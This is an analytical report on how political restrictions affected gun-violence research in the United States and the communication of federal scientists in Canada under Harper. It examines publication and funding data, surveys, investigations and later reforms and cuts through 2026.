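The most quoted measurement comes from Ted Alcorn, then research director at Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for gun control. In 2017 Alcorn reported that publications on gun violence fell by 64% as a share of all scientific publications between 1998 and 2012. The share fell because the number of gun papers hardly changed while the rest of science grew.

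Lott told Congress that research "never actually declined", and his data largely agree with Alcorn's. In Lott's count, medical journals published about as many articles on firearms in 2012 as in 1996, while the number of all medical articles rose by 133%, so the share of articles on firearms fell by about 57%. Alcorn and Lott disagree about how much gun research would have been published without the restrictions. More than half of the expected papers were missing by 2012 if gun research would have kept pace with medicine, but none were missing if it would have stayed level anyway.

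The growth of science as a whole is a poor guide to how much gun research would have grown after 1996, because much of that growth came from other countries and new subjects that have no connection with American gun injuries. But gun research had been growing quickly until 1996, so there is little reason to think its growth was about to stop by itself.

In 2013, Ladapo and colleagues compared the number of publications on firearms and young people before and after the 1996 law with the numbers for other leading causes of death among the young. This is close to the difference-in-differences method. According to Stark and Shah's *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence* (2017), gun publications increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010. The comparison fails if interest in guns would have declined for another reason. An obvious candidate is the fall in the American gun homicide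 rate, by almost half between 1993 and 2000, which made the problem seem less urgent.

Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, estimated when the trend changed instead of assuming it changed in 1996. They searched a large database for American gun-violence studies and calculated their share of all papers in the relevant fields. They then used a program that fitted a series of straight lines to the logarithm of that share and selected the years in which the slope changed.

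| Years | Yearly change in share of publications | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | +11.1% to +24.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% | −7.6% to +14.6% |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | −12.8% to −3.7% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | +15.1% to +26.1% |

Growth in publications stopped in 1996, the year of the rider, but the decline did not begin until 2002. Lost grants would probably reduce publications only after a delay, since a team that won a three-year grant in 1995 would collect data until 1998 and might publish from it until 2001 or later. The halt in 1996 therefore came too soon for lost grants to explain it. Researchers may have turned to other subjects when they saw the campaign against the CDC, or the field may have been reaching its natural size.

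Federal money also cannot explain the start of the recovery. The share began to rise around 2011, before Sandy Hook and the NIH's new programme. In the fitted trend, it fell by just over half from 2002 to 2011, then more than tripled, and by 2018 it was about twice its 1996 level. Publications had recovered before Congress gave the CDC any new money for gun research. The dates are approximate because they depend on how many changes of slope the fitting program allows. The paper's text reports two changes for the combined fields, but its table of results has four.

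The share of papers about guns fell most clearly in the social and behavioural sciences, where it dropped by 9.8% a year from 2001 to 2011. The fall in the life sciences was about half as steep, and the brief fall in clinical sciences was not statistically significant. Criminologists did not rely on the CDC the way medical researchers did, so the loss of CDC grants does not fully explain the decline.

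Lott's strongest argument is that little of the research had federal funding in the first place. In his sample of medical articles from 1992 to 2013, only 3.2% acknowledged any. Most studies used existing police or health records and needed no grant. But publication counts don't reflect the size of each study, so losing a few expensive studies that depend on large grants can leave the number of papers almost unchanged.

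### Spending compared with deaths

Stark and Shah measured whether gun research received as much money and attention as the number of gun deaths would predict. They added up federal research funding and publications from 2004 to 2015 for each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. They then fitted a line to the logarithms of these totals to predict the usual funding and number of publications for a cause with a given death rate.

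Based on the number of deaths it caused, gun violence was predicted to receive $1.4 billion in research funding, but it received $22 million, or 1.6% of that amount. The predicted number of publications was 38,897, and the actual number was 1,738, or 4.5%. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, killed about as many people, but gun-violence research received about 0.7% as much funding as sepsis research.

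These numbers show a large gap but don't establish its cause. The study has no data from before 1996, so it cannot show whether the gap widened after the rider. Injury research in general receives little money relative to the number of deaths injuries cause. Falls had even less funding than guns relative to their death rate, though no rider restricted research on falls. But gun violence received less than two other causes of injury, car crashes and poisonings.

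Lott objected that equal deaths do not justify equal spending, because laboratory research on sepsis costs more than analysing crime statistics and funding should depend on how many lives the next dollar would save. He is right, so the 1.6% figure does not measure how underfunded the field was. The dollar total is also uncertain. Lott searched the same federal database and found $21 million for the seven years from 2008 to 2014, almost as much as Stark and Shah found for twelve years.

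### Private and state money

Foundations and some states eventually replaced part of the missing federal money. By Lott's account, a group of donors called the Fund for a Safer Future had put together $16 million by autumn 2013, and the businessman Michael Bloomberg had given a large, undisclosed amount to the Bloomberg School of Public Health at Johns Hopkins University. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, announced a $20 million fund for gun-policy research that it hoped would reach $50 million. In 2016 California's legislature moved to provide $5 million for public health research on firearms, and New Jersey provided $2 million in 2018.

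Even after adjusting for inflation, these sums were larger than the $2.6 million a year that the CDC had lost, but the largest came at least 17 years after the rider. Some donors also wanted particular results. Lott notes that part of the Fund for a Safer Future's money went to campaigning for stronger gun laws, which exposes researchers to the same charge of advocacy that led to the rider. In his data, private money supported a record 23 papers in 2013 but accounted for only about a quarter of that year's increase.

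Private and state funders also could not easily replace national data collection. A foundation can pay for a survey, but it cannot require hospitals or police forces to report shootings in a common format.

### The loss of people and data

Campaigners for gun control said in 2013 that the rider had driven experts out of the field and kept young researchers from entering it. Wiebe, who studies gun injuries at the University of Michigan, tried to trace who had trained whom. Wiebe started with prominent researchers, moved on to their co-authors, and recorded the year each person first led a published study of guns and public health. If the senior author of that study was an established gun researcher, Wiebe counted the newcomer as the senior author's trainee. Otherwise, Wiebe counted the newcomer as the founder of a new line.

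The map shows 14 founders by 1990. Another 17 entered in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s, bringing the total to 79 by 2020. New people continued to enter during the leanest years, but the number entering did not grow. Only 35% of the founders' trainees went on to train someone themselves, and most of the 24 researchers in that third generation had appeared within the previous five years.

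Wiebe had no comparison field, so it is unclear whether 35% is unusually low. Many recent trainees have not yet had time to train anyone. Wiebe acknowledges that a paper's senior author is not always a mentor, and the map does not record when people left. The map is consistent with a field that lost a generation of teachers, but also with a small field in which few people spend their whole careers on one subject.

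The evidence that data suffered is more direct, though it comes mostly from interviews. For *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* (2025), Million, Bossaller and Gidakovic interviewed 15 researchers and staff connected with gun-violence prevention, who together named 43 sources of data. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has called this system "disordered and highly segmented". Researchers often had to combine records that used different definitions. Data on people who survive a shooting are especially poor, because some victims avoid hospitals and some hospital records do not mention a gun. The CDC's system for recording violent deaths has limited information on where they happened.

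Million and colleagues link these problems to the years without funding, when data collection continued only in places that had other support. Criminologists were less affected because they used crime records. But medical privacy law and differences between states also make records hard to link. One interviewee had spent years trying to get data from their state, while Colorado employed a data scientist who could link injuries to criminal histories and welfare records. Federal grants might have encouraged more states to do the same, but could not have compelled them.

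### Unanswered questions about gun laws

In 2005 a review for the Community Guide, a CDC-supported collection of public health recommendations, found too little evidence to decide whether any of the firearm laws it examined worked. RAND has since reviewed the evidence on individual policies several times. It gives its highest rating to the evidence that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce deaths and injuries among young people. For many other combinations of law and outcome, it has found the evidence inconclusive or found no studies that met its standards.

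More money alone would not have settled these questions. States often pass several gun laws at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, explain that researchers therefore often estimate the effect of several laws together. One way is to score each state by its number of laws, but that treats a background check and a waiting period as interchangeable. A state with only background checks would get the same score as a state with only waiting periods, even if only background checks save lives.

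Basic facts about the gun market are also missing. The government publishes how many guns factories make, but no one systematically collects data on sales or transfers, according to RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes*. The Dickey Amendment did not cause this gap. A separate 1986 law forbids the federal government from building a registry of gun owners.

Lott rejects RAND's conclusions, saying that it left out dozens of peer-reviewed papers finding that laws allowing people to carry guns reduce violent crime. The disagreement is partly about which statistical methods are good enough. Researchers could narrow it with better data on who carries guns and on shootings that people survive. Collecting such data is expensive, and the CDC stopped funding that kind of work.

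### Federal funding returns

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The next month Congress stated, in a report accompanying its spending law, that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. Congress left the rider in place and added no money for this research. The 2020 budget provided $25 million a year for research on gun injuries, split equally between the CDC and the NIH.

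Total federal spending was higher because the agencies also used their general funds. Lin and colleagues found that five agencies awarded an average of $53.7 million a year from 2020 to 2022 (the paper's text misstates this as $536,600, but its table gives the right amounts). The NIH provided $33.5 million of that, the CDC $16.3 million and the National Institute of Justice $2.1 million.

In an earlier study, published in 2024, Lin and several of the same colleagues reported that registered clinical trials on preventing gun injuries rose by 90% after the funding resumed, and publications by 86%. A clinical trial tests a measure, such as giving patients a gun lock and advice on storage, by comparing people who receive it with others. Trials are expensive, so the increase in trials matters more than the increase in papers. It is less certain that federal money caused these increases, because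 publications had been rising steeply since about 2011, and gun homicides jumped in 2020, which would have attracted researchers in any case. Many papers that appeared in 2020 and 2021 must have come from projects that began before the new grants.

The revival is too recent to have built what a continuous programme would have. A doctoral student who started on one of the first grants in 2020 would only now be beginning an independent career. Political support also remained weak. Some Republicans in Congress argued that grants to evaluate state gun laws violated the rider, and there were proposals to end the funding.

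### The injury centre since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off thousands of employees at the CDC and other health agencies. The CDC lost more than 2,400 employees, including teams that worked on gun violence. Its Division of Violence Prevention lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, according to the University of Michigan, which cites reporting by The Trace, a news organisation that covers guns. The administration also dismissed dozens of people from the unit that runs WISQARS, a public database of deaths and injuries.

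The layoffs extended beyond gun research. NPR's *With CDC injury prevention team gutted* reported that they eliminated teams working on car crashes, drowning and falls among the elderly. They also eliminated the team for traumatic brain injury, the subject to which Congress had moved the gun money in 1996. In its proposed 2026 budget, the administration listed the injury centre among programmes it described as "duplicative, DEI or simply unnecessary" and better run by states. Hostility to gun research may have played some part, but the range of subjects suggests a broader aim of shrinking the agency.

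Axios' *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* reported that the injury centre had lost about 200 people. Sharon Gilmartin, who directs the Safe States Alliance, an association of injury-prevention professionals, told Axios that WISQARS and a related system now existed "in name only" because the people who knew how to run them had gone. The Department of Health and Human Services replied that it remained committed to keeping injury data available. The Fulcrum reported that the department planned for the centre to keep its work on suicide and its system for recording violent deaths.

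Congress did not accept the cuts. On 15 January 2026 the Injury and Violence Prevention Network (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, asked members of Congress to fund the centre at the level in the Senate's bill. That month Congress passed a spending law that specified money for more than 200 health projects and required the department to keep enough staff to do its statutory work, but the law set no minimum staff number for any programme. ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) reports that in August many of the dismissed employees were still on paid leave, barred from working while courts considered the layoffs. Grants to states mostly continued, but the experts who assessed which programmes worked were absent.

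Political support for the injury centre had widened by September 2026, when members of Congress from both parties wrote to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., about its staffing and the obstacles to hiring, according to Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026). None of the 64 members who had signed letters backing the centre in May 2025 were Republicans.

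ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that the union for CDC employees counted 95 new hires across the agency from January to July 2026, equal to 16.5% of the staff it had lost. That percentage implies losses of about 580 people, far fewer than the 2,400 first laid off, probably in part because the agency had reinstated some of them. The union listed injury prevention among the fields where programmes had money but few people. The centre now lacked the staff to use the money Congress was providing, whereas in 1996 it had kept its staff but lost its money for gun research.

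### The dispute over defensive gun use

Political pressure has also affected what the CDC tells the public. Its web page on gun injuries once reported that Americans used guns in self-defence between 60,000 and 2.5 million times a year. The low estimates come mainly from a government survey in which only people who report being the victim of a crime are asked about self-defence, so it may miss cases. The highest comes from a telephone survey of about 5,000 adults by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz, published in 1995.

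Small surveys tend to exaggerate rare events. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 adults used a gun in self-defence last year, and that 1% of the other 4,995 falsely say they did, by mistake or invention. The survey will record about 55 cases, eleven times the true number. Devin Hughes, founder of the gun-violence research group GVPedia, illustrates the problem in *The CDC's New Gun Statistic Has an Alien Abduction Problem* (Armed with Reason, 2026) with a poll in which 2.5% of respondents said aliens had abducted them in the past year. The problem is real, but it does not establish the true number of defensive gun uses. *The Use of Firearms to Defend Against Criminals*, a chapter in a 2005 National Academies review, noted that researchers had paid far less attention to the defensive use of guns than to the harm they do.

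GVPedia and other advocates of gun control presented their objections to CDC staff in 2021. In an email quoted by Fox News, the director of the Gun Violence Archive told the agency that the 2.5 million figure "needs to be killed". The CDC removed all its estimates in May 2022 (The Trace, 2022). Hughes says the agency first carried out a thorough internal review. Critics saw a scientific agency giving in to lobbyists after private meetings. The statistical objection justified a warning about the high figure but not the removal of the low ones, which come from a different kind of survey.

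Republicans in Congress pressed for the estimates to return. The page included them again by 24 August 2026, according to *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data* (2026) in the NRA's American Rifleman. A note on CDC's *About Firearm Injury and Death* (2024) attributes the new text to a National Academies report and warns that estimates vary considerably by data source.

In October, an article from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, *CDC fixes website claims after low-balling data of guns used for self-defense* (Meilstrup, 2026), reported that the page now gave a range of 500,000 to 2.5 million. The old range had at least shown readers that the estimates differed by a factor of about 40. The range Meilstrup reports no longer includes the government survey's estimates, so the remaining ones differ by a factor of five.

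## Communication rules for Canadian federal scientists

Canada's Conservative government, led by Stephen Harper from 2006 to 2015, controlled how federal scientists spoke to journalists. The scientists could still do research and publish it in journals, but they needed approval, often from a minister's office, before giving an interview. A new Liberal government lifted the rules in November 2015. Harper's government also harmed research in other ways, by cutting science budgets and making part of the census voluntary.

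### How a scientist got permission to speak

Some control of interviews predates Harper. Fisheries and Oceans Canada adopted a media policy in February 2004, under a Liberal government. Under the policy, communications staff became the first point of contact for journalists, but designated spokespeople could answer factual questions, including questions about research, without an approved text. Democracy Watch, a group that campaigns for open government, published this policy and many other internal documents with a report on the treatment of federal scientists.

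Environment Canada had no formal communication policy until November 2007. In a presentation that month, its communications managers told senior staff that the department should have "one voice". They listed problems with letting scientists and regional offices answer calls themselves, including that interviews sometimes surprised the minister.

In briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, the department described the procedure it had in place by 2012. A media officer took the journalist's request, found a suitable spokesperson and gathered material for an answer. Unless it was a routine weather question, the officer then sent a proposed response to the minister's office and recommended either an interview or a written reply. The minister's office made the decision. Requests from major news outlets, and those about climate policy, water quality or polar bear protection, also went to the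 Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet.

Natural Resources Canada, which covers mining and energy, introduced a similar rule in March 2010. *Media rules muzzle federal scientists*, an article from the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reports that the rule applied even to research on the last ice age. Scott Dallimore, a geoscientist at the department, had helped write a paper about a flood that swept across northern Canada 13,000 years ago. He told communications staff that the paper had no expected connection to minerals, energy or man-made climate change. They still insisted on approval from the minister's office, partly because the reporter worked for a national news outlet. Permission came after the reporters' deadlines had passed.

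### The Arctic ozone paper

The best-documented case concerns David Tarasick, an Environment Canada scientist who studied the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In October 2011, the journal *Nature* published a paper he co-wrote showing that the Arctic had lost more ozone that spring than scientists had ever observed there.

A few days before publication, a media officer told Tarasick by email that "proposed responses" to a journalist's questions were with a senior official for review. Tarasick replied, "I haven't given you any proposed responses." The department recommended an interview, but the minister's office refused. Journalists instead received a written statement that they could attribute to Tarasick. The department later said that Tarasick had written it. Tarasick could have done so in the days after the email, but the exchange shows that officials were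 reviewing answers in a scientist's name before the scientist had given any.

About two weeks after publication, the department began to offer interviews. Three broadcasters declined, having already run their stories. Another journalist never got an interview with Tarasick, although 17 government employees exchanged 197 pages of emails about the request, according to the Terry Project's *Newly Released Emails Show how the Harper Government Silences Scientists*.

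The written statement gave the main facts about the danger. Ultraviolet levels had been as much as 60% higher under the ozone hole in spring, and were 3–5% higher than normal over Canada that summer. But the refusal prevented journalists from asking Tarasick what the figures meant while the story was still news.

### Refusals, delays and scripts

Environment Canada's own statistics suggest that the department did not often refuse journalists' requests to interview its scientists. In 2011 it granted 248 of 272 requests, or 91%. In 2013 it granted 246 of 316, or 78%, according to a letter to staff from its two most senior officials, reported by The Narwhal, an environmental news site. The number of refusals therefore rose from 24 to 70.

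These percentages leave out the effect of delay. An interview granted two weeks late counts the same as one granted within the hour, and a reporter with a deadline that afternoon may not ask at all. In March 2012 Tom Spears, a reporter for the *Ottawa Citizen* working on a story about snowfall, called NASA, the US space agency, about a project it ran with Canada's National Research Council. Spears reached a NASA scientist and finished the interview in about 15 minutes. The council took a day, during which 11 employees exchanged more than 50 emails, and sent five bullet points hours after the deadline.

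Two years later The Canadian Press, a news agency, asked to interview Max Bothwell, a federal expert on an alga known as rock snot. Global News' *Trying to get Environment Canada to talk about rock snot* reported that the request led to 110 pages of emails involving 16 communications staff but no interview. The story ran without Bothwell. One page of background notes in the file linked the alga to climate change, which may explain the caution.

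Some delays lasted months. In January 2011, Kristi Miller, a fisheries department scientist, published a study of why salmon were dying in British Columbia's Fraser River. The Privy Council Office barred Miller from giving interviews because a judicial inquiry was examining the salmon's decline, and Miller first spoke publicly about the work in August, as a witness at that inquiry. Protecting an inquiry is a more ordinary reason for silence than avoiding surprises for a minister, though the scientists' union called it "a convenient excuse". Phil Thomas, who tested fur-bearing mammals for toxic chemicals near Alberta's oil sands, advised a reporter on questions only Thomas could answer. Months later, Thomas's department still refused the interview, according to The Narwhal's *Federal scientist says worst part of being muzzled was not being able*.

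Officials also wrote answers for scientists to give. In November 2011, at a conference in Boston, Environment Canada researchers presented results that generally confirmed earlier university findings of pollutants in snow near the oil sands. They brought a script of 20 questions and answers. For five of the questions, including the cost of better monitoring and whether the department was too lax, they were to say that they were not in a position to answer and refer the journalist to someone else.

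Governments commonly reserve policy questions for policy officials. But the script also shaped how the scientist would describe the danger. It openly stated the main finding and noted that tests had found no toxicity in river water. If a journalist pressed the scientist about human health, the scientist was to say that some of the same substances occur in barbecued steak. That is true but is little help in judging the risk, which depends on the dose.

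### The 80% fall in news coverage

An internal Environment Canada document stated that the 2007 policy had reduced media coverage of climate change science by more than 80%. Climate Action Network Canada, a coalition of environmental groups, obtained the document, and the press reported it in March 2010. The Pembina Institute's *Report raises troubling questions, suggests reasonable solutions* (2010) describes the figure more narrowly, as a fall in coverage of the department's own climate scientists. The broader claim is implausible because one department's interview rules could hardly cut all coverage of climate science by four-fifths.

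The available counts fit the narrower reading. Global News' *Climate-change scientists feel 'muzzled' by Ottawa* reported that four prominent scientists who had often spoken for the department on climate appeared in 99 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2007 and in 12 in the same months of 2008, a fall of 88%. In an exchange with the department's communications chief, Charles Slowey, the journalist Mitchell Anderson said that stories citing the department's climate scientists fell from 45 to eight over about two years, or by 82% (Slowey and Anderson 2010, *Feds Fire Back at Tyee's 'Muzzled Scientists' Column*). He gave no source for these figures.

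Neither count has a comparison group, and interest in climate change was falling for other reasons. The Canadian Journalism Foundation cites research showing that climate stories in major Canadian newspapers declined steadily after peaking in 2007. A Mount Royal University analysis of three national papers found that climate coverage fell sharply when other crises displaced it, such as the financial collapse of 2008.

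These trends cannot explain most of the fall. The second nine-month period ended in September 2008, just as the worst of the financial crisis was beginning, and *Debating Canadian Climate Change Policy* (2014) treats 2007 and 2008 together as a peak period for national climate coverage. Even if all climate coverage had halved between the two periods, the four scientists would have appeared in about 50 clippings in 2008. They appeared in 12, about three-quarters fewer. A better test would compare their coverage with that of university climate scientists, whom the policy did not cover, in the same newspapers.

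The document also suggests how coverage could collapse while the department kept granting most requests. The department's scientists had noticed a large drop in requests, especially from leading news organisations, whose reporters often had to finish a story the same day. If those reporters had stopped asking, the 91% approval rate covers only requests from reporters who could wait. The department replied that it had answered 254 climate-related requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009. The increase shows that journalists were coming back, but without a figure for 2007 it is impossible to tell how many had left.

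### The 2013 survey of scientists

In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union that represents most federal scientists, had the polling firm Environics Research survey its members online. Of the 15,398 people invited, 4,069 (26%) took part. In PIPSC's report on the survey, *The Big Chill* (2013), 90% of respondents said they were not allowed to speak freely to the media about their work. 86% believed that if a departmental decision threatened public health, safety or the environment, they could not say so publicly without fear of censure or retaliation. 48% knew of cases in which their department had withheld information and left the public, industry or officials with a false or incomplete impression.

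The most quoted figure, 90%, is also the least informative, because the question asked whether scientists could speak "freely and without constraints", and few employees of any large organisation could say yes. Many respondents did not want complete freedom either, since 61% thought the government should usually share its findings, with restrictions in certain cases such as national security.

Only 15% strongly agreed that they knew of such cases; the other 33% in the 48% figure agreed somewhat. The figure is also hard to interpret because hundreds of respondents could have had the same well-known case in mind, and newspapers had covered Tarasick's and Miller's cases at length. The same problem affects the finding that 50% knew of cases in which political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment. PIPSC published no list of incidents, so outsiders cannot check how many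 there were or how serious they were.

The survey questions about scientists' own experience are more useful. Of the respondents, 37% said managers or public relations staff had stopped them in the previous five years from answering a journalist or member of the public on a matter within their expertise. When asked how often anyone had told them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document, 24% answered "often" or "sometimes". That figure includes pressure from businesses and campaigners, and it drops to 19% for supervisors and political staff alone.

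The union, PIPSC, was campaigning against the government's science policy at the time, and members with a grievance had more reason to reply. Its margin of error of 1.6 points covers only chance variation, not any difference between those who replied and the 74% who did not. The survey still shows that more than a few people were affected. If the 37% applies to everyone who replied, about 1,500 scientists had an answer blocked, which is a tenth of everyone invited, even if no one else did.

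No earlier survey had asked federal scientists these questions, either. One respondent with 20 years' service had never seen such a policy before Harper's election, but the survey shows only that control and fear were widespread in 2013, not how much either had grown.

### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The University of Victoria's Environmental Law Clinic and Democracy Watch took their evidence to Suzanne Legault, the Information Commissioner, who independently enforces Canada's access-to-information law. *Canada to probe alleged 'muzzling' of scientists* (2013) reported their allegation that the government had stopped researchers from discussing prehistoric floods, the Arctic ozone hole and snow. Legault investigated from March 2013 to February 2018, finishing more than two years after that government lost power.

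Legault examined how departments had applied their media policies from 2002 to 2014. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes*, she found nothing wrong with the written policies. The wording of the government-wide policy was consistent with the principles of open access and had not changed significantly over that period, which began four years before Harper took office. But in practice departments did not follow the policies' stated aim of meeting the public's need for information. Legault also found that the civil servants who took part in the investigation were afraid, which was consistent with the union's survey.

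Legault upheld the complaint against six of seven government bodies and rejected it only for the defence department, according to National Observer's *Harper government broke its own rules by muzzling scientists, investigation finds* (2018). This is stronger evidence than the survey, because Legault had access to internal records and had no stake in the union's campaign. Her published summary gives no estimate of how many interviews departments blocked or how long approvals took.

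Departments had restricted scientists even when their written policies were acceptable, so better policies alone would not protect scientists. Legault recommended that the government train staff in their right to speak, check whether they felt able to use it, and require departments to collect data on how they released scientific information. Scott Brison, the minister responsible, replied in a letter that some departments already collected such data voluntarily. Legault noted that the letter contained "no firm commitments" to carry out her recommendations.

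### The government's defence

Environment Canada defended its policy as standard practice. Slowey wrote in 2010 that many public bodies had similar rules, and that the rules ensured quick, accurate and consistent answers. Since 2008 the department had responded to more than 6,000 media requests, and its scientists published over 700 peer-reviewed papers a year.

The publication record is the strongest part of this defence. Tarasick, Miller and Dallimore all published their findings in leading journals, where other scientists could read, test and build on them. Their disputes with the department were about interviews. The media rules might appear harmless if judged by the number of papers.

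But few members of the public read journals, and local officials who need to know about a pollutant may not read them either. The 6,000 responses are also less impressive than they sound, because the department estimated in 2012 that up to half of its daily media calls were about the weather, and a written reply counted as a response even if it arrived after the deadline.

The claim about speed is the weakest. Routing calls through a central office can prevent contradictory answers, but the records of the Spears and Bothwell requests show large groups of officials spending hours on simple questions. In a 2013 survey comment, one scientist described a hypothetical undersea earthquake that threatened a tidal wave. Reporters would call the scientist who had the data, but that scientist would have to seek permission, so the reporters would turn to someone less well informed. Calvin Sandborn,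 a lawyer at the Environmental Law Centre, made a more serious allegation, that fisheries scientists needed political approval before warning the public about red tides, algal blooms that can make shellfish deadly. He cited unnamed scientists, and neither he nor the Commissioner's summary identified anyone harmed by a delayed warning.

Ministers were not responsible for every refusal. Jake Enwright, a former spokesman for a Conservative industry minister, said in 2018 that he "literally had to fight" with civil servants when he wanted a scientist to speak to the media. He gave no details, but later evidence also suggests that some managers preferred the tight rules.

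### Budget cuts and the census

The media rules left research capacity largely intact, unlike the budget cuts, which reduced it. Critics often describe "muzzling" and the cuts as one attack on science, and the two could reinforce each other through a form of chilling effect. Democracy Watch argued that people who had seen colleagues laid off and knew that a media officer was recording their interviews had good reason to avoid embarrassing the government.

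The motive for the cuts is harder to establish than their effect. Harper's government was reducing spending generally after the financial crisis, and the 2012 budget also cut departments that did no science. Katherine Bagley (2012), a journalist at InsideClimate News, reported that hundreds of researchers had lost their jobs in what local scientists described as a slow unravelling of climate and environmental research. Researchers who find other work rarely come back when the budget recovers, so these losses were among the hardest to reverse.

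In 2010 the government declined to give new money to the Canadian Foundation for Climate and Atmospheric Sciences, which had funded nearly 200 projects. The environment minister, Jim Prentice, said it was time to assess what the foundation had achieved with the $110 million it had received since 2000. Physics Today's *Budget cuts end Canadian climate research lab* (2010) relayed a report that PEARL, an Arctic laboratory about 1,000 kilometres from the North Pole, would close as a result. PEARL survived and later received new federal money, but any measurements it missed while short of money could not be made afterwards.

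Fisheries and Oceans Canada closed most of its research libraries. The department said it was merging collections, digitising material and discarding duplicates. Scientists feared the loss of unpublished reports and old survey data that existed nowhere else. Unlike a published book, the only record of a crew's catch in a particular bay decades ago cannot be replaced. Without a full inventory of what the department threw away, no one can say how much of the loss was permanent.

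The Experimental Lakes Area, a group of 58 small lakes in northwestern Ontario, had a better outcome. Since 1968, researchers had been able to change a whole lake there, for example by adding a pollutant, and compare it with untouched lakes nearby. Their experiments helped show that phosphorus causes algal blooms, which led governments to limit it in detergents. The 2012 cuts ended federal funding for the site, according to the Ottawa Citizen report *Canadian scientists to march in Ottawa to protest 'death of evidence'*. Ontario's government then offered money, and the non-profit International Institute for Sustainable Development took over the site in 2014.

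The rescue worked because another government was willing to fund the site and an outside body could take over its operation before the lakes' long records were badly interrupted. Few federal programmes could be transferred so easily. A national census, for example, could not be taken over by a province in the way that a research station within its borders could.

In 2010 the government announced that a voluntary survey would replace the compulsory long-form census in 2011. The census asked a sample of households detailed questions about work, income, housing and origins. The government argued that the state should not threaten people with punishment for refusing to answer personal questions. *Stephen Harper the Expert?* (Maclean's, 2010) reported that prominent researchers linked the decision to broader concerns about how the government used evidence.

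The government sent the voluntary survey to more households to make up for lower participation. About 69% responded, compared with about 94% for the 2006 long-form census. A larger sample reduces chance error but does not correct for differences between people who answer and people who do not. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 households are poor, and that half of the poor households reply, compared with three-quarters of the others. The survey would get 100 replies from poor households and 600 from the rest, giving a poverty rate of 14% instead of 20%. Surveying ten similar towns would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 14%.

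The Liberal government restored the compulsory form in time for the 2016 census, so the institution recovered within one census cycle. But the gap in the 2011 data is permanent. Researchers who study change over time must either skip that year or rely on weaker figures, especially for small communities.

### Lifting the rules

The Liberals had promised to end the restrictions during the 2015 election campaign. On 6 November 2015, two days after they took office, the science minister Navdeep Bains said that federal scientists were free to speak to the media about their work. The government withdrew the old communications policy in May 2016. In December 2016 PIPSC reached tentative contracts with the government that recognised scientists' right to speak about their research. The contracts also required every department with ten or more scientists to adopt a scientific integrity policy, a set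 of written rules protecting research from political interference.

Under the contract clause, scientists may speak about science and their own research without being designated as official spokespeople, as long as they respect the public service's code of ethics. Earlier media policies had relied on letting managers decide who counted as a spokesperson. The clause did not give scientists a general right to criticise government policy. In 2018 the union, Brison's department and the government's new chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, drew up a model integrity policy for departments to adapt.

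A new minister can withdraw a predecessor's statement, but changing a union contract requires negotiation with the union, and a scientist whose manager breaks the contract can file a grievance. But contracts expire, and Parliament can pass laws that override them, so Brison's office overstated the clauses' strength when it said they ensured that "no future government could repeat these attacks". No government hostile to its scientists has yet tested the clauses.

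PIPSC repeated its survey in mid-2017, about 19 months after Bains's announcement. It invited 16,377 members, and 3,025 (18.5%) replied. The table compares the main results from *The Big Chill* and PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*.

| What scientists reported | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not speak freely to the media | 90% | 53% |
| Could not publicly raise a danger without fear of retaliation | 86% | 73% |
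| Had been stopped from answering a question | 37% (past five years) | 20% (since 2015) |
| Knew of suppressed information | 48% (no time limit) | 29% (since 2015) |

The first two questions were about the present in both years, so they provide the fairest comparison. Scientists felt much freer to talk about their work but only a little safer reporting a danger. That difference makes sense, because the new rules gave clearer protection to scientists who explained their research than to those who accused their department of putting people at risk.

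The other two rows show less improvement than they seem to, because the 2017 questions covered a much shorter period. If blocked answers had continued at the earlier rate and had been spread randomly among scientists, about 14% of scientists would have experienced one in 20 months. If the same people had kept experiencing them, the share could have been as high as 37%. The 20% reported in 2017 falls between the two, so it cannot show whether managers were blocking fewer answers. The lower response rate also weakens the comparison.

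Several respondents blamed their managers. One wrote that middle management carried on "as if there had never been an election". Debi Daviau, the union's president, said the government had changed its policy "but nobody seemed to know about it". The union had a reason to stress unfinished work, since it was asking for more training and stronger whistleblower protection. But the complaint fits Legault's conclusion that the restrictions lay more in practice than in the written rules. The government took days to lift the formal restriction, but the habits it had encouraged were still common almost two years later. Recovery time can't be calculated because no one knows what share of scientists felt free to speak before 2006.

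Later research found that the problem persisted. *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*, published in The Conversation, reported that 92% of the environmental researchers surveyed had experienced some interference with their ability to communicate or conduct research. Because that figure covers any kind of interference and does not describe federal scientists as a whole, it does not show that conditions had returned to those of 2013.

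### New job cuts and access to records

The protections that Canada adopted after 2015, including a contractual right for federal scientists to discuss their results, do not protect scientists' jobs. In November 2025 the Liberal government of Mark Carney presented a budget that would shrink the federal workforce to about 330,000 by 2028–29, roughly 40,000 below its peak. Science departments began cutting posts under this plan in 2025 and 2026. The cuts extend across the public service and do not single out unwelcome findings, so they are not clearly a restriction on research. They could still have a greater effect on research capacity than the media rules.

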